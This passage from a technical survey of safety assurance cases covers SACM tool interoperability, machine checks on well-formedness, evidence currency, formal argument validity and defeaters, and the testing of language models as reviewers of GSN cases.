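The 2.4 draft adds six points, for features such as assessments and dates. One covers "joins", which specify how several premises combine. The draft defines a CAE argument node as a kind of join, so a tool that conforms to the main points but skips joins may have trouble with the draft's version of CAE. Another new point covers diagrams. According to OMG's *SACM View*, tools will be able to save a diagram with its model, so the customer could see the engineers' layout as well as their claims.

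### What tools have done in practice

Evidence on the use of SACM is thin and mostly old. *Current and Necessary Insights into SACM* (de la Vara, 2014) reviewed 28 publications that analysed or implemented SACM or discussed how to use it. Fifteen only noted a possible relationship between SACM and their own results, or suggested investigating one. Just one had a realistic and fairly detailed example. The academic interest was also concentrated, with people connected to a single research project, OPENCOSS, contributing to 12 of the 22 publications on safety.

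Six of the 28 publications were about tools. De la Vara found that one tool, CertWare, had implemented SACM, while AdvoCATE was claimed to comply with it and three others with its argumentation part. None seemed to use the latest version, and it was unclear whether any had implemented the whole standard.

Five years later, Wei and colleagues examined AdvoCATE, CertWare, D-Case Editor, Astah GSN and ASCE, a commercial tool from Adelard. Each had its own GSN metamodel, so a GSN model from one might not open in another. The claimed SACM support in all five was for version 1.0, which predates the redesign. ASCE's claimed support extended to 2.0, but its published mapping still referred to the old elements. Wei and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey of two decades of tools, in which 32 supported GSN. Most of the tools surveyed didn't store their cases as models.

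Wei and colleagues had helped to write SACM and were building their own tool, so they had an interest in showing that the other tools had fallen behind. Still, Denney and Pai's descriptions of individual tools also suggest that exchange would be difficult. TurboAC, used mainly for medical devices, supported only GSN's goals, strategies and solutions, so it could not have represented any of the contexts in the case for X. NOR-STA could export its own argument model as GSN diagrams.

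A direct test would send a case from one tool to another and back, and count the differences. De la Vara, Wei and colleagues, Denney and Pai, and Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues do not report such a test. Their findings on SACM support predate versions 2.1 to 2.3, so today's tools may do better. Anyone planning to rely on an exchange should first try it with a small case that includes a shared evidence item, an assumption and an unfinished claim.

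### Related metamodels

Several other projects store assurance arguments in a form that programs can use, each for its own purpose.

The OPENCOSS project and its successor, AMASS, covered evidence management and compliance with standards as well as the argument, because a manufacturer seeking certification has to handle all three. The OPENCOSS team proposed an extension to SACM for building safety arguments from components. AMASS produced an open-source certification platform that connected assurance cases with engineering artefacts, and its software became known as OpenCert. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues count AMASS among several earlier efforts whose results are now deprecated or not publicly available.

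OntoGSN lets engineers query and update an assurance case. It is an ontology, a formal description of concepts and relations that reasoning software can process. Its designers translated the GSN standard, sentence by sentence, into 468 formal statements and 58 rules. An engineer can ask, for instance, which of the lowest goals have no solution, and for X the answer would be C3. A converter reads and writes ASCE files. OntoGSN doesn't check the wording of claims, so it would accept a goal that makes no sense.

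OMG's Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) is for engineers who analyse hazards in general modelling tools. OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* lists GSN alongside methods such as fault tree analysis, so engineers could keep a fault tree and the argument that relies on it in the same set of models. The version 1.0 specification, OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) Libraries and Profiles* (2021), includes a normative GSN file, but the file covers only the core notation. A reviewer pointed out that patterns and modules were missing, and OMG resolved the issue by adding a note (*Scope of GSN covered by RAAML*, 2021). RAAML has since reached a 1.2 beta. The SACM 2.4 draft also contains a GSN profile, so OMG now has two machine-readable versions of GSN.

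### One common metamodel or several simple formats

One practical reason to use a common metamodel is that it can reduce the number of converters needed between tools. If five tools each have their own format, direct exchange between every pair takes 20 one-way converters. Exchange through SACM takes ten, one into SACM and one out of it for each tool. SACM can also hold information that a notation leaves out, such as details of the evidence and defined terms. Wei and colleagues built their tool, ACME, on this idea. Its users draw the argument in GSN and use SACM for the evidence and vocabulary.

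The arithmetic holds only if everyone agrees on the converters, and so far they don't. Annex C, the 2019 mapping and the 2.4 draft differ on strategies, solutions or assumptions, so two tools could both convert to SACM and still read each other's output incorrectly. A large metamodel is also more work to implement. In 2014 de la Vara objected that nobody had shown a need for most of SACM's classes, since no published example used them. Later papers have supplied examples, which show how to use the classes but not that projects need them.

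A format for one notation avoids much of this. If X's engineers, their supplier and their regulator all use GSN, a GSN format can keep contexts, assumptions and undeveloped goals exactly as the engineers drew them, and converting through SACM only adds chances for error. If the supplier sends a case in CAE, a GSN format helps little and SACM is the more sensible choice, provided the two companies first write down how they will translate strategies, context and assumptions.

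## What a machine can check in an assurance case

If a tool finds no errors in an assurance case, the case has passed only the checks that the tool ran. Four questions need separate answers, and for each one the table gives a fault in the case for control system X that the check should expose.

| Question | Fault in the case for X |
|---|---|
| Is the model well-formed? | An evidence link starts at a claim instead of a report |
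| Is the evidence current? | The fault tree report describes hardware that the owner has since replaced |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The argument covers H1 and H2 but leaves out H3 |
| Are the premises true? | X has a fourth hazard that nobody noticed |

### Is the model well-formed?

A model is well-formed if it obeys the metamodel's rules on elements and links. SACM expresses some of these rules in the Object Constraint Language (OCL), so that a program can test them. In SACM 2.3, OMG gives this rule for AssertedEvidence, the link from evidence to a claim:

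```
self.source->forall(s|s.oclIsTypeOf(ArtifactReference))
```

Here `self` is the link under test, and `self.source` is the set of elements it starts from. Every element `s` in that set must be an ArtifactReference, SACM's pointer to an artifact. If an engineer drew an evidence link from claim C6 to claim C5, the program would report an error.

The engineer could support C5, the claim about how often H2 occurs, with the fault tree report for a different control system. The model would still pass because the link starts at an ArtifactReference, even though the report is not evidence about X.

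The rule uses `oclIsTypeOf`, which accepts only the exact type, so GSN solutions would violate the rule in a tool that defines them as a subtype of ArtifactReference. The rule also misspells the standard OCL operation `forAll`, so a strict OCL program would reject the rule before testing any model.

To catch the wrong report, a tool needs some information about what the text means. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the people writing the case label each node with an object, a property and an environment. For a drone, these might be the flight software, "fit for purpose" and the intended operating conditions. A tool turns the labelled case into logical rules, and a reasoning program looks for inconsistencies and gaps. If the engineers had labelled C5 with X and the report with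 the other system, a rule could detect the mismatch. The labels come from people or, with limited success so far, from a language model, and a wrong label can hide the fault.

### Is the evidence current?

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to develop a system around its assurance case, using the tool ACME. Each Artifact element in the SACM model records a file's location and type, and contains a short program that returns true or false. When an engineer evaluates the case, ACME opens the files, runs the programs and marks any evidence that fails. The files can be spreadsheets, design models or formal proofs.

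Their case study is an underwater vehicle. One program reads a spreadsheet of possible failures in a sensor's power supply and calculates a standard hardware measure:

```
1 - (rate of dangerous faults that no safety mechanism catches
     / total failure rate of the safety-related parts)
```

The result must be above 0.9. The safety-related parts in the published table total 129 failures per billion hours, of which 8.5 are dangerous and uncaught, so the result is about 0.93. If the error correction on the microcontroller's memory caught 90% of faults instead of 99%, the result would drop to about 0.86 and ACME would flag the spreadsheet.

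X's engineers could attach a similar program to the fault tree to compare the calculated probability of H2 with the limit in C5. If someone entered a worse failure rate for a part, the next evaluation would show the problem. But if a technician fitted a different part and nobody updated the file, the check would still pass. The programs can also be wrong. In one example from the vehicle, Wei and colleagues describe a check on transitions t4, t5 and t6 of the control software, but the printed code looks up t4, t6 and t7.

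The same approach can work while a system is running, and the DEIS project's Open Dependability Exchange metamodel builds on SACM for this purpose. Wei and colleagues explained in 2019 that an assurance case links to models that serve as its evidence, and sensor data updates those models during operation. An algorithm periodically re-evaluates the case, and the system uses the result to determine whether it is safe to operate. Wei and colleagues considered runtime hazard analysis unrealistic because it needs human effort. A re-evaluation of X might therefore reveal that H2 had become too frequent, but not that there was a fourth hazard.

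ACCESS includes a runtime check that repeats every 50 milliseconds. Wei and colleagues tried it in simulation because the vehicle was not ready for trials. The check tests whether obstacle readings are within plausible ranges, such as a depth between −10 and 0. It ignores the time stamp, and the model's initial values are all zero, which is within every range, so a sensor that had never sent a reading would pass.

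### Does the conclusion follow?

A machine can check the reasoning only if the argument is written in a formal language. Takeyama and Kinoshita (2012), in *Assurance Case as a Proof in a Theory*, treat a case as a theory, which contains the vocabulary and basic assumptions, paired with a proof in that theory. They write both in Agda, a language for programs and proofs. In Agda a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so the type check that catches ordinary programming errors also checks the proof.

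For X, the theory would list the hazards and define "acceptably safe", and the proof would derive C1. If the theory listed three hazards and the proof covered only two, Agda would reject the proof. If someone later added a newly discovered fourth hazard to the theory, Agda would reject the old proof too. This approach fits ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 well, since a note in the standard compares basic assumptions to the axioms of a formal system. Takeyama and Kinoshita also sketch how to express rebuttals, which they consider necessary because modern systems are vague in places and keep changing.

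Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, formalised a prose version of the three-hazard example in PVS, a verification system. In outline, the argument is:

```
Premise:     the hazards are H1, H2 and H3
Rule:        if every hazard is handled, the system is safe
Lemmas:      H1 is handled; H2 is handled; H3 is handled
Conclusion:  the system is safe
```

PVS proves the conclusion but assumes the premise. Formalising the argument was useful in itself because it showed that the claim about how the developers built the software had no clear connection to the hazards. Rushby added a rule that a hazard counts as handled if the rigour of the software's development matches the hazard's severity.

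Rushby then considered a reviewer who worries that H2 and H3 might occur together. He gave each premise a switch called a *defeater*, so that "p" becomes "if there is no defeater for p, then p". When the reviewer turns on the defeater for "handling H2 and H3 separately is enough", PVS can no longer prove that the system is safe. The developers add a second reason, experience with a similar system, and the reviewer doubts that too. The developers and the reviewer then agree that at least one of the two reasons must hold, and the proof succeeds again. PVS checks that this premise is enough for the proof, but it can't check whether the premise is true.

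Isabelle/SACM stays closer to the standard metamodel. It implements SACM inside Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, and lets authors link claims to formal verification results, according to the University of York's *Isabelle/SACM*. Wei and colleagues used it for the part of the underwater vehicle's software that slows the vehicle near obstacles. One claim is that this software cannot deadlock, that is, reach a state where nothing more can happen. The evidence for this claim is an Isabelle proof about a model of the software. When they deliberately introduced an error, the proof failed and ACME marked the evidence.

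The claims in the Isabelle file are still English sentences, and an inference only records that one of them supports another. Isabelle can check that the links lead to existing elements and that the attached proofs succeed, but not that the lower claims imply the claim above them. Three claims in the published example are declared "needsSupport", including the claim that the real software matches the model.

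### Formal evidence for four robots

Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automated more of the process. An engineer enters a requirement in a template, and a tool turns it into a formal assertion. A checker tests the assertion against a model of the software, and another tool attaches the result to the matching claim in a SACM case. A failed check goes into the case as well. They applied this to 12 assertions about four robots:

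| Robot | Assertions | Checker | One of the properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery | 3 | PRISM, for probabilities | The chance of running out of power at each of eight offices is below 0.5 |
| Painting | 4 | FDR, for sequences of events | The voltage setting goes to 0 when the power supply is off |
| Underwater vehicle | 1 | Isabelle | The safety software cannot deadlock |
| Maintenance | 4 | FDR | The planning component cannot deadlock |

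PRISM confirmed that the robot meets the limit on running out of power at each of the eight offices. This only weakly supports the claim that the robot delivers the mail, because a robot with a one-in-eight chance of running out at each office would meet the limit and still be certain to run out somewhere.

The painting robot's property is also weaker than its wording suggests. For this assertion, FDR checks only for forbidden sequences of events, so a controller that froze when the supply failed, without setting the voltage to 0, would pass.

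People have to find problems like these. Yan and colleagues note that the completeness of a case also depends on whether its claims and requirements are adequate, and they assume that an engineer will review the result before it goes to a certifier. Engineers also have to investigate failed checks and put each requirement into the template, which took five to ten minutes per requirement. Automatically generating assertions and attaching evidence took less than a second per robot.

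### Does the argument have to be sound?

All this raises the question of how strict the reasoning in an assurance case has to be. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 seems to give a strict answer in its definitions:

1. An assurance case provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim.
2. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises.
3. If an argument is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion must be true.
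4. Therefore, the top claim of every assurance case is true.

Yet clause 4.1 of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard lists the validity of the inferences among the sources of uncertainty. This is not strictly a contradiction, because an argument can be valid while its readers are unsure whether it is. Oddly, though, if one premise turns out to be false, the document was never an assurance case. The clause also refers to a "degree of validity", although under the definition an argument is either valid or not. It seems to use "validity" loosely, to mean something like strength.

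Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, proposes a way to keep strict logic and still allow for doubt. Reviewers judge whether the evidence for a claim is strong enough to accept it. Steps from claims to other claims must be deductive, meaning that the lower claims guarantee the upper one, so all the uncertainty is in the evidence. Rushby calls an argument sound if it meets both conditions. This is weaker than the definition in 15026-2, since strong evidence can still support a false claim.

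Rushby gives two reasons for rejecting inductive steps, in which the lower claims make the upper one likely but do not guarantee it. First, reviewers can check a deductive step on its own, but they can't do this for an inductive step, because if the gap between the lower claims and the upper one matters, something elsewhere in the case has to make up for it. Second, nobody can measure the gap. If the developers know what is missing, they should add it as a premise, and if they don't know, they can't say how much it matters.

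The step from C2 and C3 to C1 is not deductive as written, because C2 and C3 could both be true and C1 still false if the developers missed a hazard. The Assurance 2.0 method would add a *side-claim* that the developers have identified all the hazards and considered them both separately and together (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*). The developers then need evidence for the side-claim, such as a record that a competent team used an accepted method of hazard analysis.

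Assurance 2.0 limits arguments to five kinds of step, and developers record objections as defeaters. They must resolve each defeater or accept it openly as a residual doubt, such as the possibility that a system designed to survive two faults might suffer three. People still make the final decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case sound only when human evaluators attest that the reasoning is justified, the evidence is strong enough and the residual doubts are negligible.

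Supporters of inductive arguments hold that a safety argument can show its conclusion to be highly probable, but not certain. They argue that the side-claim about hazards only moves the doubt, because "we have found all the hazards" is as uncertain as the step it repairs. Rushby accepts that strictly deductive steps may be very hard to write, but replies that this may reflect how hard assurance is. The point about measuring the gap is less convincing, because engineers might know how often past hazard analyses missed something without knowing what the current one missed. They could use that record to judge an inductive step, or as evidence for the side-claim. Still, the deductive version has the practical advantage of stating the doubt as a claim, which a reviewer can question.

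Graydon argued in 2015 that the benefits of formalising assurance arguments were unproven. Rushby cites a study by Greenwell and colleagues that found logical fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined, and the flaws that two reviewers detected differed considerably. This is some evidence of a need, since it shows that human review is unreliable, but it doesn't show that formal logic would improve it.

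The ACCESS evaluation is also inconclusive. One engineer worked by hand, one used general modelling tools and one used ACME. They took 505, 262 and 87 minutes respectively for one subsystem, and 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes for another. With only one engineer per method, differences between the engineers could explain part of the gap. Wei and colleagues also didn't measure how many bad arguments each method caught.

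### Defeat and disagreement in SACM 2.4

The draft of SACM 2.4 lets authors record that a claim is defeated or undefeated according to the "understood logic of the inferences". It doesn't specify which logic that is, so authors don't have to choose a side in this dispute. One team could use strict deduction and another a logic that allows exceptions. The recorded status doesn't identify the logic, so a team that sends its case to another has to explain which one it used.

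OMG defines the links in terms of defeat. In an ordinary inference, if the source is undefeated, the target is undefeated too. If isCounter is true, an undefeated source defeats the target. Evidence likewise either "undefeats" a claim or defeats it.

A claim can be undefeated without being supported, however. isDefeated is false by default, so C3, which has no argument, counts as undefeated until someone objects to it. If C2 is also undefeated, the inference makes C1 undefeated, although half of its support is missing. A program would have to check the needsDevelopment flag as well. The definitions also don't determine what happens to C2 if the operator's log defeats C5. C2 has lost a reason to count as undefeated, but no link makes it defeated.

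The draft also lets several people assess the same case. Each assessment can mark gaps and can replace, add or delete elements, and a reviewer can flag an element for rechecking. For every judgement about defeat, the model can record one of three mechanisms:

- **byOpinion:** the assessor decided. This is the default.
- **byLogic:** the status follows from the logic of the inferences.
- **byRule:** the status follows from one or more stated rules, which the model must refer to.

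Suppose the developers of X consider the step to C1 undefeated, and a reviewer considers it defeated because X5, the assumption that all hazards have been identified, is in the wrong place. Both judgements are "byOpinion". A further assessment can include both in order, and the later one overrides the earlier. The model preserves both opinions, but their order doesn't establish which is right. A company could also have a rule that any claim is defeated if its evidence is more than a year old, and a program could apply that rule without relying on anyone's opinion.

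### Are the premises true?

A program can calculate how strongly evidence supports a premise, if people supply the numbers. Rushby suggests comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. In an invented example, a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time, so a pass is fairly weak evidence. If the developers first make sure that the specification is testable, the figures become 99.5% and 13%, and a pass is stronger evidence. Rushby stresses that the inputs are not realistic, and thinks such models are mainly useful for helping people decide what evidence to collect.

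The same applies to X. A computer can recalculate the fault tree, but a person has to judge whether the failure rates are right and whether the parts fail independently. X5 has no calculation for a computer to repeat.

Language models can at least read the claims and reports and comment on whether they make sense together. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested this on GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They wrote established review criteria as logical predicates, including possible problems and fixes, and built prompts from them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then reviewed the cases. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the reviews' strengths and weaknesses by topic.

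DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented things and sometimes gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. All four models are more than a year old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

Graydon and Lehman criticised such uses of language models in a 2025 report for NASA. A coherent and informative review can still miss the fault that matters, and none of the three measures counts how many known faults a model finds. A more direct test would be to plant faults in a set of cases, such as a misplaced assumption or a report from the wrong system, and count how many each model finds and how many it reports that aren't there.
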